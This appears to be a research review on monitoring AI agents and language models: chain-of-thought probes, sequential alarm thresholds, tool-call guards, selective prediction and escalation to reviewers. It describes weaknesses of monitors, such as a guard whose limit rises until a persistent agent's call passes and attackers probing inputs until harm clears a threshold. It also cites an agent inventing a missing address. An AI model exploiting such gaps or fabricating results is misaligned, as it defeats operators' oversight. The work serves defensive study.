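Token probabilities are a weak signal. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) tested them on mathematics solutions by Mistral-7B, scoring each step by its least likely token. With a false alarm rate near 30%, this caught about half of the wrong solutions, while flagging at random would have caught 30%. A separate model trained to judge steps of mathematical reasoning caught more than 90%, but it has 7 billion parameters, about as many as the model it was checking, so using it as a screen takes substantial compute.

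### Predicting the answer from unfinished reasoning

Reasoning models write a chain of thought, a working-out in ordinary language, before they answer. Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, tried to predict from part of that chain whether the final answer would be safe. They gave open models harmful requests, cut each chain off after each sentence in turn, made the model answer from there, and labelled the answer safe if the model refused. They then trained a linear probe on the activations at the end of each sentence. They scored the probe by F1, which combines the share of safe answers it finds with the share of its "safe" predictions that are correct. Guessing scored 27 out of 100.

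For a 7-billion-parameter model, F1 rose in roughly a straight line from 50 with none of the reasoning to between 75 and 80 with all of it, which implies about 63 to 65 at the halfway point. Chan and colleagues conclude that a reliable prediction takes about half the chain. How far ahead the probes predict also matters. When they were trained to predict the answer 50 sentences ahead, F1 was 50 to 60 after 30 to 40 sentences of reasoning, but only 35 to 40 after five or fewer. Surprisingly, probes trained only on complete chains did better at predicting ahead than probes trained to do so, which suggests that the model's answer is often fixed early and the later reasoning elaborates on it.

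*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) found an even earlier signal. In four open models, a probe at the first token of the reasoning predicted refusal with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95. The signal appears as the model finishes reading the prompt, so a probe run before generation can pick up most of it. Eight answers sampled from the same first 20% of a reasoning chain nearly always agreed. The written reasoning sometimes switched between refusing and complying, but about 74% of those switches came when the outcome was already nearly certain.

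The two studies differ on how much waiting helps. Their scores aren't directly comparable, and Ri and colleagues trained their probe at the position where they used it, on far more prompts. The probe takes so little compute that an operator can run it continuously from the first token. But the gap between the two groups' activations shrinks in the middle of the reasoning and widens again at the end, so a threshold that works at the first token may not work later.

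Reading a model's activations works better than reading its text. On one of the benchmarks used by Chan and colleagues, GPT-4.1-nano scored 52 reading the text, while the probe scored 69 reading the activations. People also did worse than the probe, and those who had studied 100 labelled examples did worse than those who had seen none, apparently because they relied too heavily on cues such as the length of the reasoning. That comparison used only 60 test cases. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) made the same comparison with a newer text monitor and a different 7-billion-parameter model. The probe still led by 4 to 8 points of balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on safe and on unsafe answers) across three benchmarks. They then trained the model to write reasoning that carried more information about its own output, without using any safety labels.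 Both text monitors and the probe improved by 3 to 11 points. An operator who controls training can therefore make the model easier to monitor, as well as improve the monitors.

All these tests predict refusal, which a model can decide at once. But *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports that when small models were stopped after their first step on GSM8K math problems, they had the right answer to under 5% of the problems they solved when allowed to continue. Agent work is usually closer to mathematics than to refusal, because the outcome depends on tool results that haven't arrived yet. Early stopping therefore works better for requests the model shouldn't help with than for tasks it might get wrong.

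### Why fifty checks need a stricter threshold

A monitor can check a model's reasoning step by step as the model runs. The monitor in *Beyond Content Safety* (2026) treats each block of reasoning between blank lines as a step. For every step, it processes the original problem and all the reasoning so far, and returns a safe-or-unsafe flag, an error type, a confidence score, a quotation of the faulty passage and a short explanation. For 50 steps of equal length, it would process about 25 times as much text as a single pass over the finished chain, unless it reused stored computation from earlier calls.

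Repeated checks also raise more false alarms. If each check wrongly flags 1% of harmless steps and the errors are independent, 50 checks will flag about 39% of harmless runs (1 − 0.99⁵⁰), where a run is one whole job from request to finish. To keep the share of harmless runs flagged at 1%, each check could flag only about 1 harmless step in 5,000.

How much this matters depends on what a flag does. The screen in the earlier cascade wrongly flagged 8% of harmless calls. If the agent works in jobs of 50 calls, about 98% of harmless jobs get at least one flag. That is tolerable when a flag only triggers a 5-cent model check, but if every flag ended the job, the agent would finish only about 2% of harmless jobs. The full cascade sent 0.4% of harmless calls to a person, so about 18% of harmless jobs would have to wait for one.

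Real checks aren't independent, because the scorer at step 31 reads nearly everything it read at step 30. If all 50 checks on a run always gave the same result, they would flag no more harmless runs than one check would. The operator can't calculate the false alarm rate per run from the rate per check, but can measure it on runs known to be harmless. The operator records the worst score each of these runs reached and sets the threshold so that only 1% of those scores cross it. The false alarm rate per run is then about 1% on similar traffic, however the checks depend on each other.

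### How a stopping threshold works

In *Sequential Density Ratio Estimation for Simultaneous Optimization of Speed and Accuracy* (2020), Ebihara, Miyagawa and colleagues trace the theory of stopping early to Abraham Wald and Alan Turing, who separately developed equivalent methods in the 1940s. Wald's test updates a likelihood ratio after every observation and stops when the ratio crosses an upper or lower threshold.

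Suppose a scorer marks 60% of steps in bad runs and 20% of steps in good runs as suspicious. Each suspicious step multiplies the likelihood ratio by 3, and each clean step halves it. For a false alarm rate of 1% and a miss rate of 10%, Wald's approximate thresholds are 90 and 0.1. Five suspicious steps in a row raise the alarm, and four clean ones clear the run. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average, provided the observations are independent and their distributions are known.

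Agent steps meet neither condition. The lower threshold is also dangerous for an agent, because four harmless steps are poor evidence that the fifth won't delete a database. A monitor should keep only the upper threshold and continue watching until the job ends.

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to agents. At each step, it estimates how many times more likely the scores so far would be in a failing run than in a successful one. On a successful run, the exact ratio behaves like the money of a gambler who starts a fair game with $1. By Ville's inequality, the gambler has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever holding $100. An alarm set at an exact ratio of 100 would therefore go off in at most 1% of successful runs, however long they last.

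The guarantee requires the exact ratio, but e-valuator only estimates it, using a simple classifier trained for each step. Sadhuka and colleagues therefore set the threshold using the highest ratio from each successful run in a calibration set. If the set has too few successful runs, the method never raises an alarm. For 95% confidence, it needs at least 29 successful runs for a 10% limit, 299 for a 1% limit, and 2,995 for a 0.1% limit.

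On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, e-valuator caught 78% of failing runs and wrongly flagged 31% of successful ones, with an allowed false alarm rate of 40%. Applying a threshold to the scorer's raw probability instead caught 84% of failing runs but flagged 60% of successful ones. Stopping early saved only a modest amount. On a mathematics benchmark, e-valuator kept 86% of the agent's original accuracy with 84% of the tokens, and skipping 16% of the problems at random would have done almost as well. The scorer evaluates each step after the tool result comes back, so an alarm about a destructive call comes after the call has run.

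Schirmer and colleagues use a simpler rule, which stops the model the first time a score falls below one fixed threshold. Their CRC Monitor (for conformal risk control) sets the threshold by counting false alarms over whole runs and adding a small correction for the size of the sample. With 99 safe runs and a 5% limit, at most 4 of them may trigger an alarm at any step. The limit holds on average over possible calibration sets, and a stricter version holds it with a chosen level of confidence. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, a summary of the work, gives these results for a 20% limit:

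| Test | Bad outputs caught: CRC Monitor | Bad outputs caught: e-valuator | Average point of alarm: CRC Monitor | Average point of alarm: e-valuator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Mistral-7B | 80% | 80% | 35% | 40% |
| Mathematics, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 76% | 40% | 49% |
| Harmful text, FineHarm | 99.5% | 99.5% | 14% | 14% |
| Red-teaming conversations | 32% | 54% | 26% | 55% |

The scorer made far more difference than the stopping rule. On FineHarm, the scorer was a model trained to spot harm token by token. A general safety classifier scored the red-teaming conversations, in which people tried to provoke harmful replies. On those, CRC Monitor caught 32%, not much more than the 20% that random alarms would catch.

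These limits cover only false alarms, so a monitor that never raises an alarm would satisfy them. *CURA* (2026) monitors agents that operate a computer through its screen, using clues such as the length of each step and phrases like "going in circles". Its "certified" alarms also come with a limit only on false alarms. Limiting the miss rate requires labelled bad runs. Good ranking doesn't guarantee a low miss rate either. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites earlier work on agents in which monitors ranked runs well but gave no usable first alarm at low false alarm rates.

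### Judging a call before it runs

A proposed tool call is the most concrete evidence, and the simplest check compares it with written limits. *RATION* (2026) describes a monitor that intercepts every call and keeps running totals, so it can catch fifty small payments that would each pass if checked alone. It blocks calls that break an explicit rule. When a call would exceed a softer limit on the agent's behaviour, the monitor holds the call and asks the agent to reconsider, then raises that limit by half to avoid repeated interruptions. After six holds, the limit is more than 11 times its original value, so an agent that keeps trying gets its call through.

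Rules can't easily catch harm that builds up from different kinds of harmless-looking steps. For example, an agent might find an internal file, move it to a shared folder and later create a public link. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a guard for such cases. A small recurrent network keeps a fixed-size summary of the run, predicts the state that would follow the proposed action, and produces two scores: one for harm from this action, and one for signs that the run is heading towards harm. The guard blocks the action if the score for immediate harm is high, holds it if the combined score is high, and otherwise lets it pass. Lin and colleagues set both thresholds from the highest score in each safe calibration run.

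The guard takes about 25 milliseconds per call, or just over a second for 50 calls. SafePred, a guard that uses a language model to forecast consequences, took more than 7 seconds per call, or over 6 minutes for 50 calls.

On SafetyDrift, the benchmark that supplied its training data, DreamGuard intervened in 96.3% of unsafe runs and 3.7% of safe ones. Every intervention in an unsafe run came before the first hazardous action, by 3.6 steps on average. When an alarm comes that early, the reviewer has to judge a step that has done no harm yet. The test seems to have included only about 27 runs of each kind, since every detection and false alarm rate published for this benchmark is a multiple of 1/27.

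With the same thresholds on three other benchmarks, DreamGuard caught 74% to 77% of unsafe runs, and its false alarm rate rose to between 10% and 29%. Like the stakes probes, it would need recalibrating on the operator's own traffic. In a live test with GPT-5.1 as the agent, DreamGuard reached a 73% safety rate while preserving 90% of task utility, the best balance of the guards tested.

### Finding the step that went wrong

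An alarm is more useful if it tells the reviewer where to look. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tests this on 596 agent runs, averaging 24 steps. Nobody attacks the agent in these runs, and any danger comes from its own mistakes. In one run, the agent is looking up hotel addresses when one lookup fails, and it invents the missing address.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 80 out of 100 on average F1 for telling risky runs from safe ones. It scored 59 for finding the risky steps and 36 for also naming the type of failure from 12 options. No model in the main comparison scored above 37 on that last task, while trained people averaged 73. The 59 is generous because an answer counts if it falls within three steps of the right one, and that seven-step window covers more than a quarter of an average run.

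Unfinished runs are even harder to judge. When Wang and colleagues cut the risky runs just after the first risky action and mixed them with an equal number of safe openings, the best score fell to 64, and the leading models tended to call risky runs safe. Part of the success on complete runs may therefore come from seeing the consequences of the risky action. More reasoning didn't reliably help: GPT-5.5 scored 73 on complete runs at its lowest reasoning setting and 69 at its highest. These tests used recorded runs, so they don't measure whether an alarm would have prevented anything.

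### A forecast as advice and as a gate

An operator can use a forecast of an action's consequences in two ways. The agent may consult it and then do as it likes, or the forecast may control a gate that each action must pass. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, compared both with no forecast at all. At the gate, a blocked agent had to revise its action and submit it again. The table gives scores out of 100 on digital office work:

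| Agent | Safety: no forecast | Safety: advice | Safety: gate | Completion: no forecast | Completion: advice | Completion: gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 84.4 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 83.3 | 85.2 |

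Advice did little to improve safety and lowered it for two of the four agents. The agents asked for a forecast in only 25% to 47% of runs. When they did, they usually changed their action, but the change improved safety in at most 20% of the cases measured. The gate raised safety for all four agents, though GLM's completion fell by 8 points.

The gate did worse on simulated household tasks. The share of runs confirmed as both successful and safe rose from 20% to 33% for Gemini, but fell for the other three agents. Some of these differences may be noise. GPT-5.6-Terra never consulted the forecaster on these tasks, yet its share was lower when the forecaster was available (22%) than when it wasn't (27.5%). Either having the forecaster available changed the agent's behaviour, or results vary that much by chance.

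The gate also used 6.3 times as many tokens as running without a forecast on office work and 3.2 times as many on household tasks. On office work, that is about 716,000 extra tokens per task. At an illustrative $1 per million tokens, the gate would have to prevent more than 72 cents of expected loss per task to cover the cost of those tokens, not counting the cost of any unfinished work.

Better forecasts may not fix this. The forecasters often missed risks more than one step ahead, though their overall accuracy could look good because most steps are safe. But for the Qwen agent, replacing the forecast's content with irrelevant text raised safety by another 3.5 points and lowered completion by 10.5. Inverting the forecasts raised safety to 90 and cut completion to 14, since an agent that does very little breaks few rules. Running each action first in an isolated copy of the environment, which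 shows its real immediate effect, gave a safety score of 84.7, no better than the ordinary forecast.

Much of the gate's benefit may therefore come from interrupting the agent and making it try again. An operator can test this by comparing the gate with one that stops the same share of actions at random.

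## Does acting only on confident cases reduce errors?

Even a gate that stops actions at random prevents some errors, because fewer actions run. To check whether a triage signal does better, researchers track coverage, the share of cases on which the system acts without escalating or abstaining, and selective risk, the error rate among those cases. Random stopping lowers coverage but on average leaves selective risk unchanged. The screen in the earlier cascade let 92% of calls through, and about 1 in 92,000 of those were dangerous, compared with 1 in 5,000 of all calls. Acting only when confidence passes a threshold is called selective prediction, and most of the evidence on it comes from models answering questions.

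### A curve from ten answers

Suppose a model answers ten questions, gives each answer a confidence score, and gets seven right. Each row below shows the result if the operator sets the threshold at one answer's score and withholds every answer with a lower score.

| Threshold | Is this answer right? | Coverage | Errors let through | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | Yes | 10% | 0 | 0% |
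| 0.95 | Yes | 20% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.91 | No | 30% | 1 | 33% |
| 0.88 | Yes | 40% | 1 | 25% |
| 0.84 | Yes | 50% | 1 | 20% |
| 0.77 | Yes | 60% | 1 | 17% |
| 0.70 | No | 70% | 2 | 29% |
| 0.62 | Yes | 80% | 2 | 25% |
| 0.55 | Yes | 90% | 2 | 22% |
| 0.41 | No | 100% | 3 | 30% |

Plotting selective risk (the last column) against coverage gives the risk–coverage curve. Selective risk can rise as the operator gets stricter. Here, cutting coverage from 60% to 30% doubles it, because the third most confident answer is wrong.

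The area under this curve (AURC) is the average of the ten selective risks, which is 0.201. Random ranking would give 0.30 on average, and a perfect ranking, which puts the three wrong answers last, would give 0.065. Franc and colleagues interpret the area as the expected error rate when someone picks the coverage uniformly at random. No operator picks coverage that way, and a screen for an agent will usually run above 90% coverage, so most of the area describes settings the operator will never use.

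### Why the area can mislead

*When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of identifying molecules, points out that the area depends on both the model's base error rate and how well the score ranks its answers. Suppose another model gets nine of ten questions right and is fifth most confident in its one wrong answer. Its score puts a right answer above the wrong one only 44% of the time, which is worse than guessing, compared with 67% for the model in the table. Yet its area is 0.085, less than half the other model's. It is the better choice for someone choosing a model, but anyone who used the area to choose a triage signal would pick one that doesn't work.

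The area also depends heavily on the few most confident answers. With ten answers, an error in the most confident one adds 0.293 to the area, and an error in the least confident one adds 0.010. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, propose dividing the errors let through by all cases instead of by the cases answered. The same two errors then add 0.10 and 0.01. This change substantially altered the ranking of 13 confidence scores on five of six datasets. Dividing by all cases also gives the number used in the cost rule, because the share of all cases that are wrong and get through, multiplied by the loss per error, is the expected loss per case.

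Comparing models at a single threshold can also mislead, because they may answer different shares of the questions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, imagine one model that answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy and another that answers 80% with 90% accuracy. Of all questions, the first model gets about 5% right and 0.05% wrong, while the second gets 72% right and 8% wrong. These figures don't show which model is better at choosing which questions to answer, because the second might also reach 99% accuracy on its most confident 5%. To find out, a researcher has to adjust a threshold until both models answer the same share.

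A model can also attempt about the right share of problems but misjudge which ones it can solve. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026), one model chose to attempt 82.4% of mathematics problems, close to the 81.8% it could solve. Only 79.0% of its choices to attempt or decline were correct, compared with about 71% if it had attempted the same share at random.

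### When a model checks its own answers

The simplest way to get a confidence score from a model is to ask it. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, had small open models answer multiple-choice questions, then asked the same model whether its answer was correct and used the probability it gave to "True" over "False". The study compared this self-verification with two scores that need no extra question. They use the log-probability of the chosen option, either averaged over its tokens or summed. ARC-Challenge consists of hard science questions, while TruthfulQA targets common misconceptions. The results for Qwen-7B were:

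| Test | Score | Error at 80% coverage | Error at 50% coverage | Coverage at 10% error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Average probability | 36.9% | 36.2% | 0.9% | 0.56 |
| ARC-Challenge | Self-verification | 27.1% | 12.1% | 46.3% | 0.89 |
| ARC-Challenge | Summed probability | 23.5% | 14.8% | 33.4% | 0.75 |
| TruthfulQA | Average probability | 44.4% | 39.2% | 0.4% | 0.59 |
| TruthfulQA | Self-verification | 39.5% | 35.1% | 0.3% | 0.67 |
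| TruthfulQA | Summed probability | 37.5% | 25.7% | 11.8% | 0.74 |

On the science questions, self-verification has by far the best ranking, yet the summed score has a lower error rate at 80% coverage. The explanation is that the two scores judge different answers. Self-verification checks the answers picked by average probability, while the summed score picks its own. Zhang and colleagues give an exact formula that separates the two effects:

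selective risk = r / c − A − D × (1 − c) / c

Here r is the error rate before any answers are withheld, c is the coverage, A is the net number of answers corrected divided by the number given, and D is the share of withheld answers that would have been wrong. Qwen-7B got 39.8% of the science questions wrong. Self-verification changes no answers, so A is zero. Solving for D shows that about 91% of the answers self-verification withheld were wrong, compared with 51% for the average probability. Even a perfect filter, with D at 100%, would leave an error rate of 24.8% at this coverage. The summed score's error rate of 23.5% is below that limit, so it must have started from better answers.

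Self-verification does better at 50% coverage, though, so the choice of score depends on how many cases the operator can escalate. On TruthfulQA, it doesn't do better at any of these settings. A model that has learned a misconception will probably endorse it when asked again, though Phalod treats this only as a possible interpretation. For TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, the filter raised the error rate on TruthfulQA from 73.5% when it answered everything to 81.6% on the half it was most confident about. All these models are small by current standards, and the larger Qwen model was better at checking its own answers.

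A confidence filter can reduce errors on average across coverage levels and still increase them at the level an operator uses. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) split scientific claims and questions into conditions, scored each condition against the evidence, and took the clearest score on any essential condition as the confidence. When checking claims, the error rate fell from about 60% to about 50% at 80% coverage, where the least confident fifth of answers are withheld. On biomedical questions, the error rate was higher at 80% coverage than at full coverage for all six models, for example 56.0% against 51.5% for GPT-4o-mini. An operator who could review only a fifth of those answers would have done better to choose them at random. The paper concludes that abstaining substantially reduces error on both tests. The area under each model's curve of error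 against coverage is lower than its full-coverage error rate, so the filter must help at lower coverage. The six results aren't independent, since one scoring model judged the evidence in all of them.

### Training a model to abstain

A developer can also train the model itself to say "I don't know". One such method, TruthRL, gives the model +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues compared TruthRL and two other such methods with a filter outside the model. They used three open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions, and set the filter's threshold to match the share of questions each trained model answered.

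TruthRL had a lower error rate than a filtered version of the model it started from. The gain of about 5 points came from answering more questions correctly, not from choosing better when to abstain. Of the answers TruthRL withheld, 84.3% would have been wrong, compared with 84.6% for a filter based on semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ. The figure for a simple token-probability filter was only 59.5%, so a comparison with that filter alone would have made TruthRL look much better at abstaining.

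That suggested training the model only for accuracy and filtering its answers afterwards. The filter in this table is a probe like those used to forecast success, but it scores an answer the model has already written. The figures are error rates averaged over the nine model-dataset pairs.

| Method trained to abstain | Trained model | Original model with filter | Accuracy-trained model with filter |
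|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

The accuracy-trained model's lead over TruthRL is small and uneven. It did better in 17 of 27 comparisons across three versions of TruthRL's reward, with a large advantage on the one reasoning model and a slight disadvantage on average on the other two. In practice, an outside filter gives operators more control, because they can change its threshold in a second when fewer reviewers are available. Retraining TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining moved its coverage by less than 5 points in eight of nine cases.

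Accuracy training often damaged the Llama model's own confidence signals. The probe held up, probably because the team refitted it to the new model.

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, tested both approaches on Qwen3-14B. A right answer scored 1 − t, a wrong one lost t, and abstaining scored 0, so by Chow's rule the model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeded t. The baseline filter used the model's own judgement of whether its answer was correct, adjusted using 500 labelled questions. The alternative was a selector, a separate copy of the model trained on 8,000 of the original's answers to predict which were right.

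On trivia questions, average coverage rose from 20.2% with the filter to 30.9% with the selector, and the error rate among the answers given fell from 23.0% to 14.5%. Those figures combine t = 0.65 and t = 0.85, and at 0.85 the filter released only two answers out of 2,000. The result at 0.65 is easier to interpret because both methods answered about 40% of questions. The error rate there was 16.2% with the selector and 23.0% with the filter. The reinforcement-learning comparisons between four ways of training the answering model were inconclusive, as results varied too much from run to run to show a reliable gain. Those twelve runs took almost 24 hours, while the three selector runs took less than two.

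### When the questions change

Terven and colleagues then applied the selector, unchanged, to NQ-Open, another set of factual questions. If its probabilities were accurate, a threshold of 0.65 would keep the error rate below 35%, and 0.85 would keep it below 15%. The actual rates were 45.7% and 33.8%. The selector's average score over the two thresholds was −0.012, below the zero it would have scored by never answering.

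The selector could still tell good answers from bad ones, with an AUROC of 0.79, down from 0.85 on trivia, but its probabilities were no longer accurate. A change of domain would therefore do less harm to an operator who sends the lowest-scoring 10% of answers to reviewers than to one who treats a score of 0.65 as a 65% chance of being correct. Like the stakes probes, the selector needs recalibrating on local cases. Terven and colleagues cite earlier work in which a confidence model benefited from seeing examples from outside its original domain.

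The grading may explain part of this failure, because it accepted only answers that matched a reference list. A person reviewed 150 responses with AI assistance and found that 40 the grader had marked wrong were right. With those corrections, the score on the new questions was −0.004, too close to zero to tell whether answering helped or hurt. The selector's advantage on trivia barely changed.

### Escalation in content moderation

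Content moderation comes closer to overseeing an agent, because the cases a model can't settle go to people. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) had language models judge whether texts and videos broke a set of content rules, then trained a simple regression to predict which verdicts were wrong. The regression used the probabilities of the possible verdicts, the model's stated confidence, and whether the model had answered that the evidence or the rule was unclear. For most models, the verdict probabilities mattered most. Leaving out stated confidence raised the calculated cost by roughly 5% to 15%. Asking the model to reason before its verdict made it more confident without making its confidence more accurate, so the team left out the signals collected that way.

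The clearest result is for GPT-4o-mini, which got 150 of about 900 text verdicts wrong. The best single signal was the gap in probability between the two most likely verdicts. The counts of errors caught can be calculated from the study's published accuracy scores.

| | Trust every verdict | Best single signal | Combined predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts sent to people | 0 | 331 (37%) | 148 (16%) |
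| Errors caught | 0 | 117 | 105 |
| Errors let through | 150 | 33 | 45 |
| Published cost | $127 | $132 | $38 |
| Reviews plus missed errors | $127 | $207 | $118 |

The combined predictor would save the operator about 7% compared with no review at all, although the published costs imply a 70% saving. The formula behind those costs counts the benefit of each caught error twice, because it leaves out the avoided loss and then also subtracts it. The last row instead adds up what the operator would pay, at about $0.85 per missed error and 64% of that per review.

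At those prices, a review covers its cost only if the verdict has at least a 64% chance of being wrong. Subtracting the avoided loss as well halves that threshold to 32%. Under the 64% threshold, using the combined predictor costs slightly less than doing nothing, because about 71% of the verdicts it escalated were wrong. Using the single signal costs more than doing nothing, because only 35% of the verdicts it escalated were wrong. All of this assumes that the reviewer corrects every error.

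For an agent that can do $10,000 of damage with each error, the combined predictor would instead be the more expensive option. It saves 183 reviews, worth $915 at $5 each, but misses 12 more errors, which could cost $120,000. The predictor is still the better signal, with an AUROC of 0.93 against 0.84, but the operator would have to set a much lower threshold for escalation. The 16% escalation rate wouldn't apply to that agent either, because the team chose how many errors to include in each test set, and in this one a sixth of the verdicts were wrong.

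The results on videos were less consistent. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the predictor cut escalations from 90 to 20 and the published cost from $51 to $40, which the paper counts as a saving. But the predictor's accuracy scores imply that it caught only 8 of 45 errors. An operator who tracked only the length of the review queue would mistake the drop in escalations for an improvement.

### Groups that gain less

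Acting only on confident cases can lower the average error rate while raising it for some kinds of case. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, using five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text where models tend to rely on a misleading cue. One task is to detect fluid around the lungs, which doctors often treat with a chest tube. A model may learn to look for the tube and so be confident that untreated patients are healthy, although they are the ones who most need the diagnosis.

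Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the model withheld more predictions. On a task that involved judging whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy in the worst group rose from 65% to 75% when the model answered only half the cases, while accuracy in the next-worst group rose from 77% to 95%. On a task about hair colour, accuracy in the worst group fell.

Withholding uncertain predictions can raise accuracy in one group and lower it in another. Suppose each prediction has a score equal to its confidence if it is right and minus its confidence if it is wrong, and the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Withholding uncertain predictions removes the scores around zero. In a group centred on +1, the model is right 84% of the time, and removing everything between −1 and +1 raises that to 96%. In a group centred on −0.25, the model is right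 40% of the time, and the same threshold lowers that to 32% because it removes a larger share of the correct predictions than of the mistakes. A stricter threshold would lower the second group's accuracy further.

Jones and colleagues found that models trained to be about equally accurate across groups improved for every group when they withheld predictions. Training them this way requires knowing the groups. A more recent method caps the error rate separately for each group, but a group on which the model makes more errors then gets fewer answers, as *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) acknowledges. In a triage system, that group's members would wait for a reviewer more often. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) notes that models tend to be less certain about groups with little training data, so even an ordinary confidence threshold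 can spread the delays unevenly.

Changing the confidence score can reduce differences in coverage between groups, but it can also raise the overall error rate. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, tested models that classify photographs of birds, where the background can mislead the model. At 80% coverage, scoring by the gap between the top two classes produced differences in coverage between groups 2.5 to 5.5 times larger than scoring by the top class alone. However, scoring by the top class alone gave a higher overall error rate. For an agent, the groups might be customers, languages or kinds of command, and the operator can at least measure the error rate and the escalation rate for each. These checks still miss small subgroups, which studies of abstention rarely examine, according to *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026).

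### Unequal losses and deliberate deception

Most of these experiments count all errors equally, and Traub and colleagues note that this is true of the field as a whole. Suppose 100 actions include nine mistakes that cost $10 each and one that costs $10,000. A filter that catches only the nine small ones cuts the error rate from 10% to about 1%, but cuts the loss by less than 1%. Bachar and colleagues assign a penalty to errors, but it is the same for every error, which they list as a limitation. A test for an agent could add up the dollar cost of errors instead of counting them, and the measure that Traub and colleagues propose allows this.

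Almost nobody in these tests is trying to look safe, either. The questions come from fixed collections, so the error rate above a threshold is an average over cases that were not chosen to defeat the threshold. TruthfulQA is a partial exception because its designers looked for questions that invite confident mistakes, and self-verification was much less reliable there than on science questions. An attacker can keep trying inputs until one is both harmful and above the threshold.

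## Which cases gain from escalation, and where should they go?

Tests of selective prediction don't measure what happens after the system withholds an answer. In triage, someone still has to deal with the case, and escalating it is wasted if the stronger check does no better than the screen, as with the noisy labels described earlier. A screen can also be wrong with high confidence. A rule that escalates only low-confidence cases will never escalate these, although they would gain the most from stronger review.

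### Learning to defer

In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) named this problem learning to defer. A model either decides a case or passes it to a decision-maker, who may know more but also has weaknesses. In their example, a model that detects melanoma does badly on the unpigmented kind. Chow's reject option would pass those cases to a doctor because the model is unsure. But if the doctor is even worse at spotting unpigmented melanoma, the model should decide anyway. If the doctor knows some other illness very well, the model should pass cases of that illness to the doctor even when it is fairly confident.

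Madras and colleagues train a model to minimise its own loss on the cases it keeps plus the decision-maker's loss on the cases it passes on. They prove that Chow's reject option, which applies a fixed penalty to each rejected case, is the special case of this method where the decision-maker's loss is constant.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020) prove in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* that a model should defer when the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right. Jitkrittum and colleagues later gave the same rule for two models, but with a penalty for deferring. Mozannar and Sontag also give a training method that treats "defer" as one more label. With enough data, each ordinary label gets a weight equal to its probability divided by 1 + q, where q is the expert's chance of being right, and "defer" gets q / (1 + q). If the best label has a probability of 70%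 and the expert is right 90% of the time, the label gets 37% and "defer" gets 47%, so the model defers.

Mozannar and Sontag show that the easier approach of training the model alone, estimating the expert's accuracy separately and comparing the two can fail when the model is too simple to learn everything. In their example, the cases fall into two groups, and the expert is perfect on the larger one. A model trained alone tries to fit both groups and does badly on both. If training takes the expert into account, the model can ignore the larger group and learn the smaller one well. Later work, recounted in *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), covers several experts, which is closer to an operator's choice between a larger model and a person.

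### Delegation value

Pona and colleagues apply this idea to safety screening. Their screen is a stakes probe of the kind McKenzie and colleagues built, and their expert is a language model that reads the text. They define the benefit of replacing the probe's score with the expert's as:

delegation value = expert's probability for the correct label − probe's probability for the correct label

The delegation value ranges from −1 to +1. Nobody knows the correct label when a case arrives, so the team trained a second probe on labelled cases that both the expert and the first probe had scored. The second probe predicts the delegation value from the same activations.

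Escalating by delegation value can differ from escalating the cases the probe is least sure about. In one case, labelled "low-stakes", a medical assistant receives a wrist MRI report. The probe correctly puts the chance of high stakes at 5%, but the expert is almost certain that the stakes are high, so the delegation value is −0.95. A rule that escalates the most uncertain 20% of a batch of 128 sends this case to the expert and gets a worse verdict. The rule measures uncertainty by how close a score is to the middle of the batch, so this case ranks as the 24th most uncertain even though the probe is confident.

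In the second case, a user asks a chatbot how to damage someone's car and gets advice on puncturing the tires. The probe rates the stakes as low with high confidence, but the expert correctly rates them as high, also with high confidence, so the delegation value is close to +1. The uncertainty rule ranks this case 100th and never escalates it. The second probe routes both cases correctly.

The labels are again GPT-4o's ratings, and a wrist scan showing a partly torn ligament could reasonably count as high-stakes, so the expert may not have been wrong in the first case.

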